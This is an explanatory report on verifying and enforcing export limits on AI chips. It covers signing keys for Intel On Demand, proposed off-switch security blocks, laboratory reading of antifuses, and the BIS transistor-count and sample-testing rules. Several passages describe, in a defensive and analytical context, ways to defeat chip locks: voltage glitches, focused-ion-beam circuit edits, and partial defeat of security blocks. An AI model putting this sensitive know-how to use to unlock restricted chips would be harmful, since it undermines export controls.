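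Intel appears to have ended the programme, though it does not seem to have announced this. According to TechSpot, Intel archived its public collection of On Demand software and documentation on 10 November 2025 and removed most of the related material from its website. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* takes this as strong evidence that Intel has abandoned the scheme, which customers had criticised for charging them twice for the same hardware. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Granite Rapids processors do not include it. Processors with the mechanism are still in use, however, and Intel presumably still has the signing keys.

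### What a signing key controls

The holder of the signing key can lift a restriction on more chips than owners could easily unlock themselves. Each On Demand licence applies to one PPIN, so 100,000 processors need 100,000 licences. A computer that signs 1,000 a second would produce them in under two minutes. Lenovo's management software can install a licence over a network, so an operator could automate installation too. Kate's physical attack on the mining card would take far longer for the same number of chips.

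A maker could also design a licence that doesn't name a particular chip. One signed file would then unlock every chip of that model, much as Nvidia's signed driver 470.05 lifted the mining limit for anyone who had a copy.

Such an upgrade changes data in a memory and leaves the chip's transistors and wiring as they were. Intel's documentation does not specify the type of memory. If it stores bits as electric charge, as flash memory does, a photograph of the die would look the same before and after. If it uses antifuses, a laboratory might find traces of the stored bits but would need Intel's help to interpret them. Either way, there is nothing to find until someone installs the licence. A maker could sign licences in advance and send them out the day after an inspection.

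More than one organisation may be able to sign. In describing the licence memory, Intel mentions a key that belongs to the OEM, the company that builds the server, which suggests that server makers can have their own signing keys. A thief who copied a private key could also sign, as could a government that could order the maker to use it. To rule out later activation, an inspector would have to know every key that the chip accepts and who can use each one. The seller's records may be better evidence of past upgrades than the chip, since every Lenovo activation key comes from the company's website.

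The US export entry for encryption products, 5A002, exempts dormant features behind this kind of lock. The exemption makes sense if the government distrusts the customer and trusts the exporter to keep the key, but it gives no assurance about what the exporter might do.

### The proposal for embedded off-switches

Some researchers want to use the same kind of licence to keep an entire AI chip switched off until a regulator approves its use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work as temporary passwords, each allowing a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence.

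The difficulty is stopping the chip's holder from disabling the check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into thousands of places on the die. Petrie's earlier design relied on firmware that counts clock cycles and stops the chip when the licence runs out (*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, 2024). That design would be quicker to introduce, but an attacker might defeat it at a single point.

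The newer design scatters small circuits called security blocks among the chip's processors. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or directing data to one of two outputs. It also keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is powered on, and works as follows:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser, for example a national regulator.
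2. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that is part of its wiring. If the licence is valid, the block increases its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the function it controls.

An owner can't reuse an old licence, because it works only with the nonce it was made for. If a million chips each had ten thousand blocks, and each block received two licences a day for five years, they would use about 3.65 × 10¹³ nonces. The probability that a new nonce matches any of them is 3.65 × 10¹³ / 2¹²⁸, or about 10⁻²⁵.

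The blocks would take up little space. Each would need about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Altered firmware would not help the chip's holder, because the blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted. A voltage glitch like Kate's, which disturbs the power supply so that a circuit makes an error, would have to succeed on thousands of separate circuits. Petrie points out that the most common focused ion beams, tools that edit circuits on a die, are too coarse to rewire the blocks on the newest chips. Placing each lock's transistors right beside the ones that compute would also make every edit likely to damage the chip.

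How well this works depends on how many blocks the attacker has to defeat. Suppose an attack has a 99% chance of succeeding on each block, independently of the others. The chance of defeating all 10,000 is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But AI chips can run with some of their SMs switched off, so the attacker doesn't need to defeat every block. If the blocks were spread evenly over 144 SMs, each SM would have about 69. The attacker could expect to defeat every block in 0.99^69, or about half, of the SMs, and could then use those SMs. To prevent this, the designer would also have to put blocks in parts that every SM needs, such as the memory controllers.

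The attempts may not be independent either, since one flaw in the design of the blocks could affect them all. Petrie therefore suggests putting several block designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography or no cryptography.

None of this restrains the holder of the private key. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage if one is stolen. Using different keys is awkward when the public key is built into the wiring, because the factory would have to change part of the printed pattern for every batch. If the private keys were lost, nobody could switch the chips on again.

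The design also depends on the chip's designer and the factory, or fab, building what they claim to build. A designer could leave a path through the chip that no block controls, or weaken the random-number generators so that old licences work again. A fab could alter the circuits before printing them. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. If the state that produces the chips is under suspicion, outsiders would have to do these checks.

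A die image is more useful here than for Intel On Demand, since the blocks and the public key are physical structures. But inspectors would need far more detail than they need to count SMs. One block contains only one two-millionth of the chip's transistors, and a small change to it could disable the lock.

If the blocks worked as intended, inspectors could add up the allowances in all the licences issued to a chip to get an upper limit on the amount of work it had done, whatever its peak speed. Neither a die image nor a benchmark provides this limit.

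Petrie does not report a prototype of the proposed blocks and estimates their size from published circuits. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, then longer to displace older chips. Some operators may object to sending out nonces from data centres that they keep disconnected from the internet for security. Nobody can add the blocks to a finished die, so they would not affect the H20s and other restricted chips already in use.

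## Reading a chip's fuses in the laboratory

A well-equipped laboratory can often read fuses that look blank in an ordinary photograph of the die. In January 2025, security researchers published a way to read a type of antifuse whose contents the supplier had called "virtually impossible to detect". Their chip was small and made with an older process, and nobody appears to have published a similar result for a chip as advanced as Nvidia's GH100.

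Reading the fuses shows an inspector which settings the maker stored. The inspector needs other evidence to tell whether those settings take effect in the chip's circuits, and different evidence again to tell whether a disabled processor would work if someone switched it on.

### The Raspberry Pi challenge

The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small and cheap computer on a single chip, which Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024. Its die has less than 1% of the GH100's area and includes 98,304 antifuse bits for encryption keys, security settings and other data. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from this memory within a month. Nobody managed it, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries and paid the full prize for each.

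One entry came from the security company IOActive, whose team describes its method in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025). The team removed the package, polished away the wiring above the antifuses and scanned the exposed contacts with a focused ion beam, a narrow stream of charged atoms that can image a surface. The beam leaves a positive charge on each contact. If the antifuse below has been programmed, the charge drains away and the contact looks bright; otherwise the charge stays and the contact looks dark. Chip makers already used this technique, called passive voltage contrast, to look for faults.

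The contrast was strong enough for software to read the bits from the images. The team scanned one of the memory's 24 sections in about an hour. But each contact serves two antifuses and looks bright if either or both are programmed, so a dark contact means that both bits are 0, but a bright one doesn't show which bits are 1. Raspberry Pi therefore wrote that IOActive had "(almost)" shown that the bits could be extracted. Zonenberg and colleagues reported in slides for a 2025 talk that a first attempt to separate the pairs failed.

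This ambiguity does little to protect an encryption key stored beside blank memory, because each bright contact then represents a single 1. Raspberry Pi suggests protecting the key by storing each bit next to its opposite, so that every pair contains exactly one 1 and every contact looks bright. The ambiguity could matter more to an inspector, because an uncooperative maker could use the same method to hide which processors it had disabled, though this would take twice as many antifuses.

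The white paper *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on test chips. Each target chip would then take one to two days, and reading the whole memory perhaps another day. A focused ion beam system costs several hundred thousand dollars, but the University of Washington rents one to commercial users for $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for staff assistance. At those rates, a few hours of scanning would cost $1,000 to $2,000, and 24 hours about $8,800.

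Reading the fuses destroys the chip, and careless preparation can destroy the data before it is read. When the team tried a different way of removing layers, every antifuse in the array changed to 1. An inspector would probably notice damage on that scale, but might miss a few changed bits.

The team also had to work out which contact held which bit, so it programmed its own patterns into test chips and looked for them in the images. This took two chips and about three days. An inspector could not easily do this with an H20, because Nvidia blocks changes to the fuses after manufacture, at least on the older GA100. Raspberry Pi has also published what the RP2350's important settings do, which Nvidia has not done for its GPUs.

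Comparing chips might help. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes how researchers decode the configuration files of FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can rearrange by loading a file. They change one element of a design at a time and see which bits of the file change. An inspector could compare fuse readings from H100s and H20s in a similar way, and match them with maps of inactive SMs like those Fan and colleagues made with software. This would probably take many chips, since each laboratory reading uses one up.

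### Which fuses leave a visible mark

The kind of fuse determines whether a laboratory needs an ion beam. The table is based on the survey by Zonenberg and colleagues and lists the process or chip behind each example. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) shows surfaces in much finer detail than a light microscope. A transmission electron microscope (TEM) shows still smaller structures but needs an extremely thin slice of the chip.

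| Kind of fuse | What programming changes | How a laboratory can read it | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-cut fuse | A cut in the top layer of metal | Light microscope, without removing any layers | Process not given |
| eFuse in the metal wiring | A gap in a thin strip | SEM, after removing any layers above | Memory chip from the 1970s, with a gap wide enough for a light microscope |
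| eFuse in the silicon layer below the wiring | Part of the strip loses its metal-rich coating | SEM, after removing the layers above | 65 nm |
| Antifuse between layers of wiring | A conducting path through an insulator | SEM, on a slice cut through the fuse | 250 nm |
| Antifuse in a transistor | A break in an insulator that can be as thin as 1 nm | TEM, electrical probes or passive voltage contrast | 40 nm (RP2350) |

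Electrical fuses are therefore much easier to read than modern antifuses. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs, also says that an SEM can distinguish programmed eFuses from unprogrammed ones. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published which kind the GH100 uses.

Before the RP2350 result, known ways of reading a transistor antifuse were slow. One laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues just over $3,000 per TEM specimen, and they estimate that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars. An inspector might need to read far fewer bits. If the GH100 had one fuse for each of its 72 SM pairs, reading them all with one specimen per fuse would cost about $216,000, or much less if neighbouring fuses fitted into one specimen.

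A laboratory can also measure each fuse's resistance with microscopic probes. Zonenberg and colleagues argue that this will always work if the probes are precise enough, since a programmed fuse must differ electrically from an unprogrammed one for the chip to read it. But the laboratory has to measure the bits one by one.

*Defense-in-Depth* warns that an electron microscope's beam can disturb the charge stored in flash memory and erase the data. Researchers have nevertheless read 350 nm flash with a scanning electron microscope, according to Zonenberg and colleagues. But if a maker keeps its licences or firmware locks in flash, an inspector might get only one chance to read them.

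### Results on newer chips

The lengths in the table are process nodes, the names of manufacturing generations. A smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors. The RP2350 is a 40 nm chip, while TSMC makes the GH100 with a process from its 5 nm generation. No published work seems to show a laboratory reading the fuses of a chip made at 5 nm or below.

Public research on taking chips apart mostly covers older processes. In the review by Karadağ and colleagues, 40 papers on recovering circuits from a die report the process node they studied, and most of these nodes are between 180 and 28 nm. Only four papers cover chips at 22 nm or below that use raised transistors like the GH100's, and none covers the newer type of transistor that followed around 2022.

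Chip makers and their suppliers can do more. ASM International, a society for materials engineers, reported on a discussion in which equipment makers showed electrical measurements of transistors in 5 nm memory cells. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* describes probing 2 nm test circuits. Both concern ways to locate defects, not read fuses. But a laboratory that can measure a single transistor at these nodes should also be able to measure a fuse, which may well be larger. On the RP2350, the basic antifuse cell is 571 by 438 nanometres, more than ten times the length in the name of that chip's node.

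Karadağ and colleagues note that because the equipment is expensive, these methods are used mostly in national security and supply-chain work. Government laboratories have little reason to publish what they can read, so the lack of a published fuse reading at 5 nm is weak evidence that it can't be done.

### Whether the chip obeys its fuses

Aedan Cullen, another winner of the Raspberry Pi challenge, got a chip to run with different settings from those in its fuses. The RP2350 has two ARM processor cores and two RISC-V cores, but only two can run at a time because the chip's internal connections can't serve more. An inspector who counted cores in a photograph would therefore count twice the usable number, regardless of the fuse settings. The fuses can disable either type of core, as well as the debugging port, which engineers can use to examine and control the chip.

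When the RP2350 starts, a circuit reads these settings from the antifuse memory. Cullen interrupted the memory's power during this read, so the circuit received the wrong values. The chip then started with its RISC-V cores running and debugging allowed, whatever the fuse settings. *Security through Transparency*, a joint paper on the challenge, also reports attacks that re-enabled disabled cores and debugging ports. A laboratory that later read the antifuses would find the original settings and could wrongly conclude that the cores had been off.

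Cullen exploited a mistake in the design, but a maker could build in an override on purpose. To rule this out, an inspector has to know the circuit between the fuses and the processors. The maker's design files should show it, including any register that can override a fuse's value, but the inspector then has to trust that the files match the chip the factory built. The inspector could partly check this by photographing the layers around the fuse memory and comparing them with the files. The memory's regular pattern makes it fairly easy to find, but an override could be in another part of the chip.

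Without the files, a laboratory would have to reconstruct the circuit from the silicon. It would remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each layer in many small tiles. Software would join the tiles, identify the wires and transistors, and work out which logic gates they form. According to Karadağ and colleagues, this requires equipment worth millions of dollars, and getting a perfect result takes several samples because preparation sometimes damages one. They consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic, so people would still have to correct the results by hand.

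This is a huge task for a modern GPU, which has tens of billions of transistors. In *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019), researchers photographed only the part of a processor that held the memory they wanted, and estimated that acquiring and processing the whole layout would take several months. Published methods may also be hard to reuse. Karadağ and colleagues evaluated 30 sets of tools or data released with papers and could reproduce the key results for only seven.

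Design files are therefore the realistic way to find an override, and only the maker can supply a complete set. If the override depends on firmware, the inspector would also need to know who can sign new firmware for the chip.

### Whether a disabled unit works

Neither a fuse reading nor a circuit diagram shows whether a particular disabled streaming multiprocessor (SM) works, since the fuse may hold the same bit whether or not the SM is defective. Looking for the defect itself is impractical because each SM contains about 280 million transistors, assuming that SMs fill half of the GH100 and that the transistors are spread evenly.

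The inspector has to power the unit and test it. A quick test isn't enough, because the unit may be marginal, like some of the extra cores that Phenom II owners switched on. The inspector also needs a way around the fuse. The maker may have an override for its own engineers, but the inspector could use it only with the maker's permission. Otherwise the inspector needs an attack like Kate's on the GA100.

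Reading antifuses in the laboratory destroys the die, so the inspector has to test the disabled units first. Testing one chip and reading the fuses of another would give information about the product in general, but not a complete answer for either chip. The maker's wafer-test records could supply the missing information if the inspector trusts them. If they list an SM as broken and it passes the inspector's test, the records are wrong.

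### Methods that leave the chip intact

The easiest way to read fuses is to have the chip output their values electrically. Many chips have a test port for this, often one that follows the JTAG standard. This method is quick, needs no microscope and leaves the chip usable, but a maker can block it. Zonenberg and colleagues note in their talk slides that the RP2350 can protect its fuses from being read through JTAG, which is why they needed the ion beam.

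An electrical reading requires a lot of trust in the maker, because the values come from the maker's own circuits, which a dishonest maker could design to report false values. A laboratory could check the reported values by physically reading the same chips afterwards. The IOActive team did this kind of check on chips it had programmed itself, and the images matched the expected pattern.

Another approach is to watch the chip while it runs. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about one micrometre, so a microscope can image the transistors through the back of the die. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) describes laser logic state imaging, in which the operator varies the chip's supply voltage at a known frequency while a laser scans the back. Transistors that are switched on change the reflected light at the same frequency, which can reveal a stored bit even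 when it isn't changing.

*Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) combines this with lock-in thermography, in which a heat-sensitive camera detects areas that warm and cool in step with a varying power supply. Its images separately show the areas of a chip that respond to the main core supply and to the supply for the USB circuits.

Optical methods have limited resolution. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) gives the smallest detail that a laser probe can distinguish as

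R = 0.61 × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres and an aperture of about 3, R is roughly 200 nanometres. Researchers have used such probes to extract keys from a 28 nm FPGA and read memory at 14 nm, but the paper considers single gates at 7 nm and below very difficult to see. According to *CAD Alignment Methodologies for Accurate and Reliable Optical Fault Isolation*, aligning images with the chip's design has become harder at 5 nm and much harder at 3 nm.

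*High Spatial and Energy Resolution Fault Isolation by Electron Beam Probing* (Joshi, Tong and colleagues, 2020) reports sharper images of logic states from an electron-beam tool built at Intel. An inspector would need such resolution to read individual settings in a GH100, but not to see which SMs are active. If the SMs fill half of the die, each is about 1.7 millimetres across, or about 8,000 times the width of the smallest detail the laser probe can resolve. The small transistors of a 5 nm chip would therefore hardly matter for mapping the active SMs, though nobody seems to have published such a map for an AI chip.

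Imaging might show how Nvidia slowed the H20's tensor cores. If Nvidia disabled three of the four in each SM, only one should light up or warm up during matrix multiplication. If it slowed all four equally, all four should be weakly active. Neither result would show whether a fuse or firmware holds the setting.

The inspector doesn't have to trust the maker as much here, because heat and reflected light don't pass through the chip's reporting software. But the image shows only what is active during the test, and a maker or owner could use software to switch off extra processors beforehand, as on the BC-250. The test program also matters, because an inspector could mistake idle SMs, like those Kuruppu and colleagues found on the H100, for disabled ones.

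The inspector also needs a clear view of the back of the die. A data-centre GPU normally has its cooler there, so the inspector may have to run the chip at low power without it. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) points out that more chips now come in packages with no plastic over the silicon, which makes access easier. X-rays can image the inside of a closed package, but Semiconductor Engineering reports that their resolution and speed are limited for structures near 5 nm.

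The IRIS paper also points out that in most laboratory inspections, the inspector examines either a sample or a chip that has passed through other people's hands, and either may differ from the chip in use. Imaging a GPU in the owner's server would avoid this problem, but the inspector would have to bring the equipment to the data centre.

### Editing the circuit

A focused ion beam can also change a circuit by cutting a wire or depositing metal to make a new connection. Someone could use such an edit to bypass a fuse and switch a disabled processor back on. Designers already make these edits to test corrections before they pay for new wafers.

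EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), which describes the company's own service, claims successful edits on 7 nm chips. It says the work takes hours and costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. The operator normally navigates with the designer's layout files, which the owner of a restricted chip would not have. Even expert practitioners do not succeed every time, according to an article from ASM International.

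EAG's estimates of how many chips it can edit are small compared with the number in a data centre. The 2020 document mentions hundreds of copies of an edit, while EAG Laboratories' *Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Circuit Edit Becomes Increasingly Valuable* mentions a "handful or tens". It also says that a machine can cost $1 million or more, is not fully automatic and depends heavily on its operator's skill.

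Suppose one four-hour edit could unlock an H20. Editing 100,000 chips would take 400,000 machine hours, which is a year's work for 50 machines running 8,000 hours each. The machines would cost at least $50 million, which a state could afford. Finding enough skilled operators would be harder, and so would removing and refitting the coolers without damaging the chips.

The work grows quickly if each disabled unit needs its own edit. An H20 has 66 disabled SMs, or 33 pairs. At one four-hour edit per pair, the same 50 machines would need 33 years. If each edit had a 95% chance of success, only 18% of the chips would have all 33 pairs restored (0.95 to the power of 33). Anyone wanting to unlock chips in bulk would do much better with a software flaw or the maker's signing key, and the maker could leave the units enabled on new chips.

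Circuit editing is more useful to an inspector, who may need only a few chips. EAG says designers use it to try out "cut-away fuses" on a working device. With the layout files, a laboratory could bypass the fuse on a sampled H20, switch on a disabled SM and test whether that SM works, even if the maker denied having an override.

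## The US rule of January 2025: counting transistors

Reading fuses in a laboratory is too slow and destructive for routine export control. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a cruder measure, the number of transistors in a package. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a chip factory to treat any advanced processor as a controlled AI chip unless the factory has specific evidence to the contrary. That evidence can be a low transistor count or a statement from a designer that the US government trusts. A chip like the H20 can pass only with such a statement.

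### Why BIS stopped relying on stated performance

Nvidia and many other chip designers have no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company such as TSMC that makes chips for others. The foundry needs to know whether a chip falls under the export rule, but TPP and performance density depend on figures from the designer, which a dishonest designer can falsify. BIS called this risk "not hypothetical" and wrote that Chinese and other buyers had persistently tried to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

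The foundry has the design file, but BIS said this may not help, because the foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the file and because it is hard to judge a chip's performance from a design file. For example, the layout doesn't show which processors the designer will later disable.

Since 2023, BIS had also given foundries a warning sign. A product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors probably needed a licence, and the foundry had to investigate. BIS later found two gaps in this test. One was that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can reach the performance thresholds. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, or 198 per billion transistors, so an equally efficient chip would need only about 24 billion transistors to reach the threshold of 4,800.

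The other gap was in packaging, because a customer could order a die with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors and hire another company to put it in a more powerful package. Two dies of 49 billion transistors each would give the package 98 billion, more than an H100 has, although the foundry would have seen only dies below the limit.

BIS concluded that controls would work better with "verifiable technical metrics". It chose the process node, which the foundry knows because it runs the process, and the transistor count, which the foundry and the packaging company can determine together. Blowing a fuse or updating firmware changes neither.

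### The presumption and how to overcome it

The rule covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, made at the 16/14 nm node or below or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or outside packaging company that wants to export such a chip must presume that the chip belongs to the upper group of controlled chips and is meant for data centres. Under the rule as BIS issued it, the company then needed a licence to export the chip anywhere in the world, unless an exception applied.

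This reversed the burden of proof, so a foundry now needs a reason not to be suspicious. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so it mainly affects shipments of dies and packaged chips back to the designer or on to the next manufacturer. When Nvidia exports a finished H20, the performance thresholds apply without the presumption.

A foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

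1. An approved or authorised designer states, for example in a data sheet, that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the upper group's thresholds.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and attests that the package has few enough transistors.
3. A packaging company on a list approved by BIS packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

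The permitted number of transistors depends on the year and on whether the package contains HBM.

| Year of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS presumably raised the later limits to allow for ordinary processors, which gain transistors with each generation. The odd figure for 2028 is probably a drafting error, since BIS set the limit of 35 billion for exports "completed in 2027" and the next one for 2029 or later. More seriously, the last paragraph of the note that creates the presumption has the test backwards. Read literally, it requires foundries to presume that chips below the limits are controlled. BIS's own explanation of the rule gives the test correctly. In February 2025 BIS corrected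 an error in the licence table of the same entry but reprinted the backward paragraph unchanged.

### How to count

The legal measure is the "aggregated approximated transistor count". BIS defines it as the sum of the approximated counts of all the advanced logic dies in the final package:

count = (d₁ × A₁) + (d₂ × A₂) + …

Here A is the area of a die in square millimetres and d is the number of transistors its manufacturing process can fit into one square millimetre. The sum excludes all memory chips and any logic dies that the foundry made with planar transistors at an older node.

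Suppose a process can fit 140 million transistors into a square millimetre, and a package contains one 250-square-millimetre die made with it. The count is 140 million × 250, or 35 billion, which is over the limit of 30 billion. However, designers rarely fill the whole die at the greatest possible density. BIS acknowledges that this count may be much too high, and lets the company use standard design software to estimate the number from the layout file instead. If the die is only as dense as the GH100, which averages 98 million transistors per square millimetre, the estimate will be about 24.5 billion and the chip will pass. If the package contains two of these dies, the total will be about 49 billion and the chip will fail.

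An outside inspector can also use the calculation from area, because it requires only the size of each die, the number of dies in the package and the process the foundry used, all of which a laboratory can work out without the designer's help. If the result is below the limit, the true count should be as well.

A low transistor count does not guarantee low performance, although BIS considers it very unlikely that a package below the limit is an advanced AI chip. At the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip with 28 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,500, which is above the upper threshold. A small chip may have a lower ratio, because it still needs memory controllers and links, or a higher one if its designer leaves out everything that AI programs don't use. A chip with a TPP above the threshold would still be controlled under the entry's performance thresholds, but the foundry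 would no longer have to presume that it was.

### The H20 under the rule

The H20 has the GH100's 80 billion transistors, more than two and a half times the limit. It also has HBM, so the higher limits for later years will not apply to it. Yet its TPP is less than half of the upper group's threshold, so the transistor count and the performance measure lead to opposite results.

Nvidia could not have solved this by disabling more of the die. A transistor in a disabled SM still takes up area and appears in the layout file. BIS specifies that the layout estimate should include "both active and passive" transistors, and makes no deduction for parts the designer will switch off.

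The H20 would exceed the limit even without its disabled SMs. If SMs contain half of the die's transistors, as in the earlier examples, the 66 disabled ones account for about 18 billion, and a purpose-built die that omitted them would have about 62 billion. The larger restriction, the slowed tensor cores, does not affect the transistor count.

The transistor count puts the H20 in the same class as the H100. This overstates what the H20 can do as sold, but would be accurate if someone could restore the die's full capability. The presumption would therefore have been a useful safeguard against hidden computing power if BIS had applied it to every designer.

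Nvidia is one of 33 companies on BIS's first list of approved designers. It can give TSMC a data sheet with the H20's TPP and performance density, and TSMC can then ship the chip without treating it as part of the upper group. TSMC is also on the list of approved packaging companies, but it can't use that status to clear the H20, because its own attestation would have to give a transistor count below the limit.

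Here the rule again relies on the designer's word, which BIS had found insufficient. The safeguard could fail without Nvidia saying anything false, because the data sheet would still be accurate if Nvidia could later restore the disabled SMs with signed firmware. The presumption also has no special provision for a die that is not yet a product. If a foundry ships GH100 dies before anyone has set their fuses, the H20's data sheet describes what Nvidia intends to do with them.

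BIS has grounds for trusting the approved companies more than an unknown customer. A committee of several government agencies considers each company's record on export controls and its ability to prevent diversion. New applicants must list the advanced chips they expect to design, with performance specifications, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Foundries must also continue their own technical checks on approved designers. But BIS doesn't ask applicants how many processors they will disable or how. With that information, officials could at least tell which chips would be much more capable if all their processors were enabled.

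Authorised designers face a lighter check. This category was meant for companies headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls, as long as neither the company nor its ultimate parent is based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Each designer gives the foundry information about itself, and the foundry reports it to BIS every quarter, along with the number of controlled chips the designer bought. The accompanying form has 21 questions, such as whether the company lacks a website or is paying more than the market price. The answers may expose a shell company, but no question concerns the chip's circuits or speed.

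BIS wrote that designers in these places bring in the vast majority of foundries' revenue. Nobody therefore needs to count the transistors in most advanced chips. The count was a fallback for companies that BIS had no particular reason to trust.

### The industry's objections

BIS received 15 public comments on the rule. In one of them, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chip makers' trade group, complained that BIS had not said whether to count dummy transistors. These are non-functional transistors that designers add so that etching and polishing work evenly across the die. The association wanted BIS to exclude them explicitly.

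This matters only when transistors are counted from the layout file, because the calculation from area doesn't depend on what each transistor does. If a die has 32 billion transistors and a tenth of them are dummies, leaving out the dummies would reduce the count to 28.8 billion and bring the chip under the limit. The request is reasonable because dummies can never compute, but BIS would have to define them narrowly. If it excluded all "non-functional" transistors, a designer could argue that this covers the ones in disabled SMs, even though someone might later switch those SMs on.

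The association also pointed out a timing problem. If a designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it can ship the wafers. The final package doesn't exist at that stage, so the packaging company can attest only to a plan. The association asked BIS to drop this requirement for shipments to approved packaging companies. That would probably reduce security only slightly, because the packaging company must overcome the same presumption before it exports the finished chip, and by then it can count the dies inside.

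The association's proposed exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors is harder to defend. The association argued that such chips are unlikely to be used for training AI. But at the H100's ratio, a chip with 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 1,980 and a performance density of 19.4, which would put it in the upper group. The density threshold is meant to catch small chips like this, which buyers could combine. As an alternative, the association suggested exempting only small chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as a direct connection between dies. This narrower exemption would not cover the designs that are easiest to combine.

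It also asked for exemptions for test chips that foundries make to check their own processes, and for wafers on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. For shared wafers, it offered a cap of 600 loose dies, or 10 wafers, per customer in each production run. Even if all 600 dies had almost 30 billion transistors each, together they would have only about as many as 225 H100s. DeepSeek used about nine times as many chips for V3, but a customer could order repeatedly unless BIS also limited the number of runs.

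BIS does not appear to have replied to these objections. The association had asked it to publish answers to technical questions. BIS issued a set of answers with its January rules, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework Limiting the Diffusion* (2025), but that was before the association submitted its comments in March.

### Changes in 2026

BIS had planned to tighten the conditions for authorised designers on 13 April 2026. After that date, a company would qualify only if it had applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after applying. A few days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December.

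A larger change took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS removed both ways of overcoming the presumption with a transistor count for certain designers. These are designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in China or another country under stricter US export controls, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A foundry can now generally overcome the presumption for these customers only if they are approved or authorised.

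The same rule formally rescinded a broader set of controls issued in January 2025, including the worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. BIS kept a worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies that ship upper-group chips for designers who are neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for designers in countries such as Israel, who cannot become authorised and so avoid the requirement only if they already have approval.

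BIS has thus stopped accepting transistor counts from the designers it trusts least, while Nvidia's H20 can still pass on the basis of its data sheet. Under the 2025 criteria, a company headquartered in China can be neither approved nor authorised. If BIS has kept those criteria, a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip from such a company is a data-centre AI chip, even if it has only 5 billion transistors.

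## The US rule of January 2026: testing samples before export

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a practical test for some of the AI chips it lets companies sell to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an independent US laboratory must review every shipment and certify that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. A laboratory can easily measure how fast a chip runs, but it is much harder to establish that the chip can't run faster.

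### What the rule allows

Before this rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused to license exports of upper-group chips to China. According to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the change followed President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and similar products. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

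The H200 uses the GH100 die with 132 SMs enabled, like the H100 server module, but has more memory. 3DTested, a minor hardware site, lists it with 141 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second and a TPP of 15,832. That TPP is nearly seven times the H20's.

The total TPP of the chips an exporter sends to China and Macau must also not exceed half the TPP it has shipped to US customers in the same product. The exporter must show that the exports will not delay US orders, that the chips are not for military use, and that the buyer screens anyone who will use them remotely. BIS expected about 100 additional licence applications a year.

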